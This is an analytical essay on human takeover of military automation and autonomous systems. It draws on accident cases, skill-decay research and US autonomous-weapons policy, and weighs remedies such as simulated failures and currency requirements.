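Hours into the flight, the pilot's console locked up. The checklist required the pilot to match the camera console's controls to those on the pilot's console before switching to it. The pilot switched without doing so, and a lever on the camera console shut off the fuel to the engine. The drone began to lose height, and the pilot did not know why. The pilot shut down the ground transmitter to trigger the drone's lost-link plan, but that plan started with a climb, which the drone could not make without engine power. It crashed at about 3:50 a.m., injuring nobody.

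Control transferred successfully to the second console, and the aircraft responded to its commands. The fallback, a lost-link plan, then failed because it required a working engine. The plan was not designed for an unexplained loss of height, and using it also cut the pilot off from the readings that might have explained the problem.

The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, attributed the crash to the skipped checklist and the absence of an instructor from the ground station. Customs and Border Protection had approved the pilot to fly the Predator B only with an instructor present. The pilot had 3,571 flying hours, but the NTSB's accident brief records only 27 in the Predator B, and general flying experience does not teach a pilot how the camera operator's lever affects the engine.

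The NTSB listed repeated, unresolved console lockups among the contributing factors. A known fault therefore made this handover necessary, and the handover's safety depended on a pilot remembering one lever during an emergency. A console that could not take over until the lever matched would have been a better safeguard than the checklist alone.

### USS John S. McCain: steering that still worked

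On 21 August 2017 the destroyer USS John S. McCain turned into the path of the oil tanker Alnic MC off Singapore. Ten sailors died. The crew believed that they had lost steering, although another station on the ship still had it. The investigators' reconstruction runs roughly as follows:

1. About an hour before the collision, the captain switched the steering system to its backup mode. This mode let several stations take control and removed some built-in safeguards.
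2. He later told a second sailor to take over the throttles, so that the helmsman could concentrate on steering. While making the change, the crew moved the steering to the second station as well and did not notice.
3. The helmsman's controls stopped working, and he reported a loss of steering.
4. The crew slowed the ship, but at first they reduced power on only one of its two propellers. The other kept pushing harder and helped turn the ship to port.
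5. About three minutes after the helmsman's report, the ships collided.

Here, people thought the steering had failed when it was working. They spent the time looking for a fault when they needed to find out which station had control of the steering. This is the reverse of a silent failure, in which the operator doesn't notice that a system has broken.

The screens could have helped, but Ding describes them as densely packed and hard for crews to interpret. Sailors regularly ignored the fault notifications and disabled the touch screen to avoid moving the rudder by accident. The captain had grown used to the backup mode partly because he did not understand some of the automated functions. Investigators also found poor technical documentation, too little training on the steering system and acute fatigue among the watchkeepers. The NTSB concluded that the touch screens' design had made the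 crew's errors more likely.

After the accident, the Navy surveyed its crews, who overwhelmingly preferred mechanical controls. In August 2019 it announced that it would add physical throttles and simplify the touch screens. It also lengthened ship-handling training for officers and began to assess those skills repeatedly during their careers.

Physical throttles should make it easier to see and feel that two propellers have different settings. They help less with the lost steering, because a sailor can hold a good mechanical control that is not connected to anything. To address that problem, each station needs to show plainly whether it controls the rudder.

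### The drone boats of 2025

There is much less evidence about the Navy's 2025 drone boat accidents. The accounts given earlier are press reports that rely partly on an unnamed source and on video. They do not establish what the operators' displays showed, who had authority over each boat or how much time anyone had.

The accident in which a boat accelerated under tow resembles the Nogales crash and the F/A-18 shootdown in one respect. In all three, a machine executed a valid command while in a state that made the command dangerous. Engineers could guard against this by giving the boat a towing mode that blocks throttle commands until someone deliberately ends the tow.

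An investigator of the July collision would want to know whether the moving boat had received the stalled boat's position and whether an operator saw any warning. The command logs should also show the last moment at which a stop order could have prevented the collision. Reuters' source partly blamed "human error", but without that evidence the term could mean a wrong command, a missed alarm or a test plan that put too many boats close together, and each would call for a different remedy.

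### Failures that recur

| Case | Confusion over control | Settings or data that did not match | Time available | Preparation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado | None established | Missile criteria too broad for Iraq | About a minute, or less than 10 seconds | New crew, trained to trust Patriot |
| F/A-18 | The director did not realise that launchers would fire automatically | Launchers on ready, batteries on automatic | Public accounts give no clear figure | Rote drills |
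| Vincennes | None, as the crew chose to fire | Possibly a changed track number | About four minutes | Little experience of Aegis under stress |
| Nogales | None, as the pilot chose to switch consoles | Lever set to cut off the fuel | Long enough to try the lost-link plan | 27 hours on the type, no instructor |
| John S. McCain | The crew did not know which station had the steering | Different power on the two propellers | About three minutes | Too little training on the system |

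Confusion over who had control was decisive in two of these five cases, the F/A-18 and the McCain. All five involved mismatched settings or data, if the track-number explanation of the Vincennes is correct. Clear labels showing who has control are therefore necessary but would not have been enough, since the Nogales pilot knew which console was flying the drone and still stopped its engine.

The Vincennes and McCain crews failed even though they had several minutes, because they misunderstood the situation. The drone boat operator in the earlier calculation just managed with 39 seconds. Extra time helps only if something prompts people to question their understanding of the situation. A large indicator at the helm reading "steering is at another station" might have prompted the McCain's crew to do so.

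Training was weak in nearly every case, but better training alone would probably not have been enough. In *Meaning-less Human Control*, Bode and Watts (2021) examined 28 air defence systems and argue that automation has left their operators with minimal but impossibly complex roles. They consider strict training necessary but not sufficient. The Tornado case supports this view. A better-trained crew might have doubted the symbol, but with no IFF reply and a poor link to headquarters, they would have had little evidence to confirm their doubt.

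Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, makes a common argument for keeping people in the loop: requiring a person to authorise each engagement creates a natural fail-safe, because the person can stop a failing weapon before it does more damage. An autonomous weapon might instead keep attacking the wrong targets until it runs out of ammunition. The Vincennes case shows that a human decision does not reliably prevent the first wrong shot, but it does not refute the claim about later shots, since people had a chance to reconsider before firing again. After the Tornado shootdown, commanders changed how Patriot operated, though the change they chose contributed to the next accident.

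Ding looks for an earlier cause in how the military buys software. In his view, the Navy and Army set their requirements early and let operators try the systems only when major changes had become too expensive. He contrasts this with the planning software for the 2021 Kabul airlift, whose developers worked closely with its users and corrected an outage within 12 hours. His argument explains why known faults remained in Aegis and Patriot. It explains accidents in general less well, because the military bought most of its software the same way, including software that never contributed to an accident. The airlift was also a single operation, and users of planning software have hours to recover from an error that a Patriot crew would have to catch in seconds.

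### What a collection of accidents leaves out

Investigators chose these cases because they ended badly, so it is risky to infer a cause from what they share. Suppose crews carry out 1,000 takeovers, 800 after poor training and 200 after good training, and 1% of each group fail. Eight failures will follow poor training and two will follow good training. An investigator who examines only those ten failures will find poor training in 80% of them, even though training made no difference in this example.

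Measuring the effect of training would require knowing how the crews in the 990 successful takeovers had trained. Case evidence is better at showing how a failure happened. For example, the position of the lever explains why the Predator's engine stopped. Data on successful console switches would not change that explanation, but would show how often pilots forget the lever.

Knowing the outcome also affects how investigators judge earlier events. Because they know the symbol was a Tornado, they see the crew's minute as time to discover the mistake, but the crew may have seen it as the time left before a missile hit them. Researchers could reduce this bias by replaying the recorded track to other Patriot crews, mixed with tracks of real missiles, without revealing which was which. If most of those crews also fired, it would be hard to blame the original crew's carelessness.

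Evidence gathered before an accident is also valuable, because interviewees cannot have adjusted their answers to fit what happened. Between September 1987 and March 1988, before the Vincennes shootdown, the US General Accounting Office interviewed people about Aegis testing. Its report appeared three weeks after the shootdown and, as Ding notes, criticised tests in which crews could work out the direction, timing and type of threat in advance.

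Successful takeovers usually leave much less of a record than failed ones. Hawley mentions anecdotes of close calls with Patriot in 1991, and Ding reports that pilots in 2003 feared flying near Patriot batteries because the radars so often locked on to them. Some of those aircraft may have survived because a Patriot crew recognised a mistake and held fire. Others may have been in no danger, or may have escaped because the computer reclassified them.

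The missing cases could change how well the crews appear to have done. Suppose Patriot wrongly classified 40 friendly aircraft as missiles during the 2003 campaign and crews caught 38 of the errors. Their success rate would be 95%, despite the two shootdowns. If Patriot made only two such errors, the crews caught none of them. Investigators would see the same two shootdowns in either case, so armed forces that want to know how well their operators take over also need to log incidents that don't end in a crash.

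## Studies of skill loss and retraining

Weak training was common in those accidents, but investigators can't measure after a crash how much skill the crew once had. Skill-retention studies measure skill loss directly by testing the same people before and after a gap in practice.

A unit can lose the ability to take manual control of its autonomous boats in three ways. First, a sergeant who steered boats by hand for five years but has only supervised them for the past two may have *skill decay*, the loss of a trained ability through lack of use. Second, a recruit who joined after the boats began to steer themselves never learned to steer. Third, if the unit's last experienced instructor retires and its emergency checklist still describes an old console, the unit can no longer teach either of them properly.

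A refresher course may be enough for the sergeant, who has been trained before, but the recruit needs the full course. Most of the research is about people who, like the sergeant, have already been trained. The unit must find an instructor before it can offer either course.

### How fast trained skills fade

Arthur, Bennett and colleagues (1998), in *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention*, pooled 178 results from studies that tested people after training and again after a period without practice. They expressed each loss as an effect size:

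$$d = \frac{\text{mean score after the gap} - \text{mean score just after training}}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

If $d$ is −1, the average person after the gap does only as well as someone who would have ranked 16th from the bottom among 100 newly trained people. The results by length of gap were:

| Time without practice | Results pooled | Average $d$ |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 day | 3 | 0.02 |
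| 1 to 7 days | 89 | −1.01 |
| 8 to 14 days | 13 | −1.52 |
| 15 to 28 days | 19 | −0.93 |
| 29 to 90 days | 33 | −0.65 |
| 91 to 180 days | 7 | −1.39 |
| 181 to 365 days | 11 | −1.03 |
| More than 365 days | 3 | −1.27 |

The paper's abstract gives −1.4 for gaps of more than a year, which does not match this table.

The apparent improvement between the second week and the third month almost certainly comes from differences between the rows, which cover different people doing different tasks. A row with many easily forgotten tasks looks worse than its neighbours. Half of the results come from gaps of a week or less, and only three from gaps of more than a year. The table shows that unused skills fade substantially, but a commander can't use it to decide when a refresher is due.

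Skill loss was also smaller for physical tasks, with an average effect size of −0.75, than for cognitive tasks such as problem solving and decision making, which averaged −1.15. The loss was −0.32 when researchers measured speed and −1.00 when they measured accuracy. An operator who is out of practice may therefore respond to an alarm almost as quickly as before but choose the wrong command, and a unit that records only response times would miss the error.

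A much larger meta-analysis, *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), covers 1,344 effect sizes from 457 reports and treats time as a continuous variable. People who didn't use a skill lost half of what they had gained in training after about 6.5 months for accuracy, 13 for speed, and 11 for measures that mixed the two. These figures are more useful for scheduling refreshers, but they apply only to skills with a physical component, such as steering, and not to purely mental tasks, such as working out why a boat has stopped.

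*A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* (Tatel, 2023), a dissertation that appears to be the basis of the 2025 analysis, helps explain why the older figures for short gaps were so high. Tatel applied Arthur's method to studies of physical skills from the same period. Accuracy fell by only 0.13 standard deviations in the first week, but by 2.51 after more than a year. Much of the early loss in Arthur's table may therefore come from tasks with no physical component, such as memorising nonsense syllables.

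Training for real jobs may also last better than training on laboratory tasks, which accounted for 88% of Arthur's results. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, a dissertation by Wang, pooled 111 results relevant to workplaces and found an average loss of only 0.38. It found no clear linear relationship between the loss and the length of the gap, perhaps because no gap exceeded six months.

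People usually relearn a skill faster than they first learned it. Tatel describes early researchers who trained themselves to type or juggle, stopped for years, and then needed less time to regain their old standard. Faster relearning helps in refresher courses, but not when an operator has a time budget of 27 seconds. Her first attempt after a gap is the best measure of her readiness, because by the fifth she has begun to relearn.

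### What researchers have tested on soldiers

Armed forces have studied skill decay for decades, partly because they call up reservists who may not have practised for months. Arthur and colleagues cite a 1982 experiment on taking apart and reassembling the M60 machine gun, in which people who kept practising after mastering the task forgot less of it later. This practice, called *overlearning*, might suit a short emergency drill such as stopping all boats.

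Tatel also cites 1999 work by Henik and colleagues on tasks such as operating a tank's gunner position or missile launcher. Soldiers' procedural knowledge declined without practice, and simple refresher exercises often failed to restore it. In another study, military physicians returning from deployment were less confident about procedures they had rarely done while away. Confidence is weak evidence of skill, however, because doctors may overestimate or underestimate their own ability.

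These studies concern people who stopped doing a task. The supervisor of an autonomous boat still sees the task every day, which might preserve some of her knowledge or only make her feel that she still has it. No published study appears to have tested military operators before and after months of supervising autonomous systems. The Clearinghouse for Military Family Readiness' *Human-Machine Integration and Service Member Well-being* (2024), a rapid review for the US Army, lists the loss of expertise as a risk but bases this on a general argument. The reviewers found little research on the psychological effects of working with such machines in military settings, and say security restrictions may be one reason.

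### Pilots who could still fly but lost their place

Airline pilots are the closest well-studied group, since they spend most of their working hours supervising automation. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots, with an average of nearly 18,000 flying hours, in a full simulator. The pilots flew arrivals, approaches and aborted landings with different amounts of automation, while a copilot carried out their instructions but offered no advice.

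The 16 pilots' hand-flying skills were mostly intact. Only two said they ever practised with both the autopilot and the *flight director* (a display that shows a pilot which way to steer) switched off. Yet without either aid, the pilots made few serious errors, and during the arrival they did not do significantly worse than with full automation.

They did much worse when they had to navigate without the flight management computer, which normally tracks the aircraft's position and moves on to each next step. All the pilots had learned to do this in training, but none still practised it. Only one completed the arrival, approach and aborted landing without a significant navigation error:

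- Four did not set the final approach course printed on their chart.
- Seven misjudged the point at which they had to abandon the landing, by two nautical miles or more.
- Three descended below the published minimum height.
- Six flew the wrong heading after abandoning the landing.

Nearly all of them could still operate the old navigation equipment. They made their more serious errors when they did not check the chart, work out where they were and decide what had to happen next.

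Casner and colleagues also staged three silent instrument failures, secretly disabling the warnings that would have alerted pilots to them. The pilots almost always remarked that something was wrong. But when one altimeter gave false readings, five of the 16 pilots did not visibly check the others, and 12 strayed more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude. When every airspeed reading was false, 15 pilots slowed the aircraft until the stall warning went off, and half of them triggered it at least four times.

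This matters for takeovers because understanding the situation usually takes longer than giving the command. The drone boat operator in the earlier calculation spent 15 of her 37 seconds on orientation. If she still steers well but has become slow at working out where the boat is and which reading to believe, an afternoon of steering practice won't help much. Her commander might also see her steer well and conclude that she is ready.

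The pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and triggered more stall warnings (0.76). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots keep their mental skills by following what the automation does, and lose them if they think about other things. This is plausible, but the researchers measured mind-wandering and errors in the same sessions, so a pilot who was tired that day could have done badly on both without having lost any skill.

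The study also had no earlier test of the same pilots, so it can't show how much skill any of them had lost. Some may never have been good at diagnosing strange failures. Three of the 16 said they had not had considerable practice at it even in their first training. Those three would need teaching rather than a refresher.

Hand-flying skills can also decay. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) cites a 2016 study in which 126 randomly chosen airline pilots flew a precision approach by hand. Recent practice predicted their performance better than total experience or the time since flight school. This finding is compatible with that of Casner and colleagues if pilots with little practice become less precise but seldom dangerously so. Casner and colleagues add that their result depends on pilots having first mastered hand-flying. Drone operators who have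 only ever clicked on waypoints have never learned that skill.

### Doctors after three months with AI

The best-known evidence on skill loss from AI comes from medicine. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced software to highlight possible growths during bowel examinations. The centres then used the software in only some examinations. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced with examinations done without it in the three months after.

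In colonoscopies done without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 examinations before their clinics introduced AI assistance and 22.4% of 648 afterwards. This was a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). All 19 doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 examinations each.

The researchers did not randomise the comparison over time, so something other than AI may have changed. The later patients were slightly younger, which should lower detection, but more of them were men, which should raise it. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, notes that seasonal variation, other changes in the patients and longer-term trends could still explain the drop. Detection of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, did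 not fall.

Even if AI caused the drop, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Rogelberg (2025) reports in Fortune that Romańczyk suspects over-reliance was part of the cause. After decades of practice, a doctor is unlikely to forget in three months what an adenoma looks like, but she might get used to waiting for the software to highlight one and search less carefully when it is off. Researchers could test which explanation is right by withdrawing the software completely and testing the doctors every week. A habit should disappear within days once the doctors know the software won't be available, while a lost skill should take longer to rebuild.

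The distinction would matter to a drone unit because reminding operators that the software is off might correct a lazy search but can't restore lost knowledge. If the software fails silently, however, nobody knows that a reminder is needed.

Suppose AI raises detection by 8.1 percentage points when it is on, as an earlier meta-analysis of 20 trials found, and lowers it by 6 points when it is off. Overall detection improves as long as the AI is on for more than about 43% of examinations. Most hospitals could easily keep it on that often, and an armed force might too, but an enemy can try to switch the software off during the most important attack.

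The 2026 review found direct evidence of skill loss from medical AI in only this one study. There is also evidence against skill loss. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on a study by Okumura and colleagues, presents their results on AI-assisted examinations as "a reassuring signal". Doctors might learn from what the software points out.

Newer experiments have begun to test whether people learn a skill properly when a machine helps them from the start. Gan and Gan cite a 2026 experiment by Shen and Tamkin in which AI assistance affected how people learned to use a programming library, and the outcome depended on how they worked with the AI. This applies to the recruit rather than the sergeant, and it suggests that her instructors should care about how she uses the autonomy as well as how often. The 2026 opinion article *From de‐skilling to up‐skilling* raises the same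 worry about young doctors, who may never acquire skills that their seniors learned by doing the work. However, learning a programming library is very different from operating a boat, and a short experiment can't show what happens over a career.

### Real practice every 50 months

Automation reduces an operator's practice even if it doesn't affect her attention. Suppose a fleet of autonomous boats needs one takeover per 500 operating hours, and each operator works 100 hours a month. Each operator then takes over about once every 5 months. If engineers make the boats ten times as reliable, she takes over about once every 50 months, which is longer than many military postings.

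| | One takeover per 500 hours | One per 5,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Average time between an operator's takeovers | 5 months | 50 months |
| Expected takeovers in a three-year posting | 7.2 | 0.72 |
| Chance of none in that posting | Less than 0.1% | 49% |
| Takeovers in a unit of 20 operators | 4 a month | 1 every 2.5 months |

The last three rows are for failures that occur at random. If the gap averages 5 months, about a quarter of the gaps will exceed 6.5 months, the time in which people lost half of their gains in accuracy. A gap of 50 months is far longer than any in Tatel's main calculations, where the longest was 24 months. Tatel estimates that people lose all the gains from initial training within one to two and a half years, so after 50 months an operator who had no other practice would probably start almost from scratch.

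Real operators may do better than this, because supervising is not complete disuse and military training usually lasts longer than a laboratory session. But one takeover is very little practice. The 7.2 takeovers in the older fleet might include three engine failures, two lost links and one navigation error.

It is also harder to produce instructors in the more reliable fleet. If they are recruited from people who have finished one posting, about half will never have carried out a real takeover. Those instructors can teach the checklist, but not which steps people tend to get wrong under pressure. Vu, Haase and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects*, describe a similar problem in offices, where staff can lose their knowledge of a process once software runs it and then struggle to respond when the software fails. A unit of 20 operators still has a takeover every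 2.5 months, so it can slow this loss by having everyone study each one.

As in Endsley's automation conundrum, operators of the more reliable boats may not take over as well as they did before. This does not mean that the fleet was safer with less reliable boats.

### Why a good machine makes practice look wasteful

A well-run organisation may let skills fade on purpose. Gan and Gan built a model of an organisation that uses both people and an automated checker to catch errors, and that pays for training and for every error it misses. In their model, evidence from the different sources adds up:

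$$D^2 = \text{baseline} + \text{human skill} + \text{checker}$$

$D$ measures how clearly an error stands out, relative to a baseline of what an untrained person could notice. Once the organisation decides how many false alarms it will accept, $D$ determines what share of errors it catches.

They compared organisations with better and worse checkers and calculated how much skill each would choose to maintain at the lowest total cost. These are simulated figures:

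| | Weakest checker | Strongest checker |
|---|---|---|
| Human skill maintained | 5.12 | 0.48 |
| Errors caught while the checker works | 86.8% | 99.3% |
| Errors caught when the checker first fails | 75.0% | 21.5% |
| Errors caught after ten periods without the checker | 77.8% | 71.5% |

With the strongest checker, one more unit of human skill would raise detection by about 0.2 percentage points while the checker works, but by about 16 points when it first fails. Failures are rare enough that the organisation saves money by dropping routine practice, and over a long period it still misses fewer errors in total, 8.8% against 15.0%. Dropping practice is therefore sensible for a business whose failures come at random, but much less sensible for an air-defence unit, because an enemy who can disable the checker will attack in the first minutes of the failure, when the crew catches 21.5% of errors.

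An armed force could instead set a minimum skill level that operators must never fall below. In the model, always keeping enough skill to catch half of the errors without the checker raises the total cost by about 15% for the organisation with the strongest checker. The force could also accept more false alarms during a failure. Raising the false-alarm rate from 5% to 20% increases initial detection from 21.5% to 50.6% with no extra training. A false alarm might make a boat operator stop unnecessarily, which often does little harm, but an air-defence crew that doubts a correct classification might hold fire on a real missile.

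The unit can't wait for a failure before it starts training. Suppose skill fades by 10% a month and new training takes four months to have any effect. To stay at the required level until then, the unit has to start with a surplus:

$$\frac{1}{0.9^3} = 1.37$$

On the day the software fails, it therefore needs 37% more skill than the minimum, unless people already in training will finish in time.

The model's main weakness for takeovers is that it omits situation awareness. It also assumes that somebody recognises when the checker has failed, so a real crew could do worse than 21.5% in a silent failure. The figures depend on invented costs and rates of forgetting, which an armed force would have to replace with its own. But the mechanism does not require laziness or complacency. A budget officer who looks only at normal operations will see little return on practice, and that return will shrink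 with every software upgrade.

### Four ways to keep or rebuild skill

#### Scheduled manual operation

The simplest remedy is to have people do the job by hand at set times. The Clearinghouse for Military Family Readiness suggests that policies could require such exercises even when automation is available. In the earlier experiments, monitoring improved after ten-minute manual periods. The study of 126 pilots suggests that recent practice also helps with handling, but it was observational, so pilots who practised more may also have differed in other ways.

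The practice has to include the skill that is fading. Casner and colleagues doubt that pilots keep their instrument scanning sharp when they steer by hand but follow the flight director's guidance. Likewise, an operator who steers a boat along a route drawn by the software practises steering but not navigation. To practise the skill that decayed most in the pilots, she could plot the boat's position herself for half an hour and compare it with the software's. The boat can keep steering itself while she does this.

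Somebody also has to record how often operators practice. In 2013 the FAA encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often. Three years later, according to Gan and Gan, government auditors found that the agency was poorly placed to determine how often pilots were doing so.

#### Simulated failures

Simulators can give operators the takeover practice that reliable machines no longer provide. One 30-minute session a month would use 0.5% of an operator's 100 monthly hours and give her more takeovers in a year than the improved boats would in several postings. The simulator need not be elaborate to train mental skills. Casner and colleagues cite good evidence that computer-based simulators can help maintain them.

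Practising the same failure repeatedly is probably not enough to prepare operators. The airline pilots who said they sometimes practised puzzling instrument readings did no better than the others when faced with Casner's three failures. The researchers suggest that their training may have covered only a few familiar faults. An instructor could vary the cause, remove the alarm, and include sessions in which nothing goes wrong, so that the operator can't assume every odd reading is a fault.

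The setting may matter as well. In Arthur's meta-analysis, people tested in different conditions from their training lost far more skill (−2.07) than people tested in similar conditions (−0.94). The larger figure comes from only four results, so it is very uncertain. The difference is still a reason to hold some sessions at the real console, at night, with other boats to supervise.

#### Currency requirements

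A *currency requirement* bars people from doing a job unless they have done it recently. US airline pilots must have made three takeoffs and landings in the aircraft type in the previous 90 days. Licensed reactor operators must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts each quarter, and those who fall short must complete 40 hours under supervision before they return. Licensed operators also take an operating test every year.

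Some of these rules already allow for differences between skills. Casner and colleagues explain that US pilots may still fly alone by sight after almost two years without flying, but lose permission to fly on instruments, which demands more mental work, after six months.

If a navy required three takeovers every 90 days, each operator would need about 12 a year. Real failures would provide 2.4 in the older fleet and 0.24 in the more reliable one, so the rest would have to be simulated. The navy would also have to specify which kinds of failure to simulate, because otherwise an operator could meet the requirement with three identical engine alarms.

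Counting how often operators practice is easier than measuring their skill, but it is only a proxy for skill. Gan and Gan propose planting known errors among correct cases and recording both the errors people miss and the correct cases they wrongly flag. Even a test with 100 errors and 100 correct cases is too imprecise to detect a small decline in one person from one period to the next. A unit with 20 operators could pool their scores to detect a decline in the group, and use individual tests to find people far below the standard.

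#### Specialist careers

An article from West Point's Modern War Institute argues that the US Army should make operating autonomous systems a profession rather than the additional duty it often is now. The writer, who served as a battalion operations officer with the 82nd Airborne Division, wants a dedicated occupational specialty within infantry and other manoeuvre units. Its members could progress from operator to technician, team leader and instructor, with recurring technical education.

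The article draws on that officer's deployment experience rather than data on skill retention. Its strongest support may be the Army's routine reassignment of Patriot crews before they became experts. A specialty would address the loss of instructors more directly than the other remedies, because experienced people would stay and teach.

Real takeovers would still be rare. In ten years with the more reliable boats, a specialist would work 12,000 hours and take over 2.4 times on average. Specialists could build up simulator training over a long career, but they would also spend ten years watching a machine that almost always works. A specialist who gets no extra training could therefore end up more complacent than a newcomer.

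### Skills that may not be worth keeping

Practice takes time from other work, and some old skills are no longer worth that time. The Modern War Institute article argues that flying by hand matters less as small drones learn to launch, navigate and land by themselves. It describes one site where a single processor could take in up to 20 sensor feeds at once. Soldiers there needed to spot false detections, resolve conflicting information and notice when the software's performance declined, and practicing hand-flying leaves less time to work on those skills.

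*From de‐skilling to up‐skilling* similarly argues that doctors could use AI to automate repetitive work and extend what they can do. Gan and Gan also accept that an organisation may need little or no human reserve if it can safely delay a decision or has another independent check. The Royal Australian Air Force, however, advises giving priority to skilled operators now because full autonomy is still immature.

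A rough calculation can help decide whether a skill is worth keeping. Suppose the 20 operators of the more reliable boats together face about five takeovers a year, and one in ten requires steering by hand. If practice raises their success in those cases from 50% to 90%, it saves one boat about every five years. At two hours of practice per operator each month, saving one boat takes roughly 2,500 hours. That is too much time to spend protecting a cheap boat on an empty sea, but it is worthwhile if the boat might otherwise hit a crewed ship.

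The same calculation would usually favour practising diagnosis, because an operator needs it in far more takeovers than any particular manual skill. Casner's study shows why the two are easy to confuse. Its pilots made errors when navigating with old equipment that few airlines now need them to use, but they could mostly still operate that equipment. They did badly at keeping track of where they were and what came next, which a pilot also needs to do when a modern computer goes wrong.

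If a unit stops teaching recruits to steer a boat by hand, it also has to remove "take manual control" from the emergency checklist and give the boat a fallback that doesn't need hand steering. Otherwise, a recruit following the checklist during a real failure will try to steer by hand for the first time.

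## What the rules require, and the dispute over relying on a human fallback

Emergency checklists assume that somebody can take manual control. US weapons policy also relies on operators who can intervene, and in June 2026 senators proposed to write manual control into law. The policy and the bills are much more precise about which controls an operator must have than about how well or how fast she must be able to use them.

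### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main US rule is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Its central requirement is that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Pentagon has not formally defined "appropriate". According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, US diplomats told the UN in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level of judgment depends on the situation.

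A person does not have to approve each shot. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written before the 2023 revision, pointed out that Pentagon policy never used the phrase "human in the loop". The revision did not add such a requirement. For takeovers, four of its rules matter most:

- *Interface.* Trained operators must find it easy to understand. It has to give clear feedback on the system's status, for instance by showing which actions the operator must perform and which the system will perform.
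- *Deactivation.* Operators need clear procedures for switching functions on and off. If the weapon counts as operator-supervised, they must also be able to end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", even after a failure.
- *Training.* The armed services must certify that operators have trained on the system, and must review the training periodically.
- *Limits on engagements.* The weapon must complete an engagement within the time and area that its commander intended. If it can't, it has to end the engagement or get further input from an operator.

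The interface rule addresses a cause of accidents. A Patriot display that showed "this launcher will fire by itself when ready" might have prevented the order that killed the F/A-18 pilot in 2003.

The training rule is weaker. The directive requires the services to review the course periodically, but not to retest the people who took it. An operator who qualified three years ago and has not taken control from an autonomous system since could still meet the rule.

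The phrase about unacceptable damage comes closest to setting a time limit, because it implies a deadline for each weapon. Testers could calculate that deadline and measure how many operators meet it, but the directive doesn't require them to. The directive assigns a senior official to oversee minimum reliability thresholds for the autonomy but has no equivalent for the operator.

New autonomous weapons generally need approval from three senior officials before development and again before fielding. Supervised air defences that protect bases and crewed ships are exempt from this approval, although their operators have the least time to intervene. They must still be tested. The directive does not cover unarmed vehicles, so it would not have applied to the border-patrol drone that crashed near Nogales even if the military had owned it.

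The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in urgent cases. Human Rights Watch (2023) urged the Pentagon to limit these waivers and make its reviews transparent. It also noted that the directive does not apply to the CIA, which has used armed drones too.

### When the link goes down

The directive's previous version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), had a specific rule for uncrewed vehicles carrying semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected. Designers had to ensure that the weapon would not start choosing new targets if the communications link failed. It could still strike a target that the operator had already chosen.

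The 2023 version omits that sentence. The omission has a limited effect, because a weapon that chooses targets after losing its link has an autonomous mode and so generally still needs senior approval. But the new version also widens the exemptions from that approval to include supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels.

A drone boat might have a gun that automatically shoots down attacking drones while an operator supervises from shore. Such a gun is exempt because the operator can intervene. If an enemy jams the link, she loses that ability, and the directive has no specific rule on whether the gun should then cease fire.

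The general rule on engagements fills part of this gap. If the gun can't finish an engagement as the commander intended, it must stop or get input from the operator, and without a link it can only stop. But the software first has to detect that the engagement is outside the commander's intentions. If an enemy sends false navigation signals and the boat's computer wrongly places the boat inside the permitted area, the gun will keep firing.

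For some weapons, human approval is a matter of procedure. According to Just Security, Anduril's Altius drones can carry out a whole mission by themselves, though the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision to attack. How such a weapon behaves under jamming may depend on a software setting, and the 2012 sentence specified what that setting had to be.

In 2026 the White House ordered the Pentagon to review and update the directive within 90 days. Just Security reported the order in July, so the deadline has passed. As of early December, the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version, so the 2023 text is probably still in force.

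### The Senate's fail-safe clause

Senator Mark Kelly introduced the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* on 4 June. The bill would require autonomous weapons and military AI to have "fail-safe mechanisms to enable manual control" for times when autonomous systems are degraded, jammed, spoofed or under attack. This requirement is weakened because the bill's design rules apply only "to the maximum extent practicable", and this one applies only "when appropriate given system design".

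An exception makes sense because a person can't usefully steer an interceptor in the last second before it hits a missile, and adding a radio for that purpose could give an enemy access to its systems. Kelly's bill separately states that it does not prohibit supervised weapons that intercept incoming threats.

This exception is flawed because a weapon's design determines whether the design rule applies to it. A manufacturer could leave out manual controls and then argue that manual control is inappropriate for a weapon without any. A narrower exception could cover only weapons whose engagements are too short for a person to affect, or that cannot maintain a link to an operator, and require a tested fallback state for them.

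The word "fail-safe" is also a difficulty. Engineers call a boat fail-safe if it puts itself into a safe state when something breaks, for example by stopping. Kelly's clause uses the word for a mechanism that lets a person take control. A boat that stops when an enemy jams its link is fail-safe in the engineers' sense, but it arguably doesn't satisfy the clause because nobody can steer it. The clause would fit the evidence on takeovers much better if it allowed the boat to stop first and accept manual control when the link returned.

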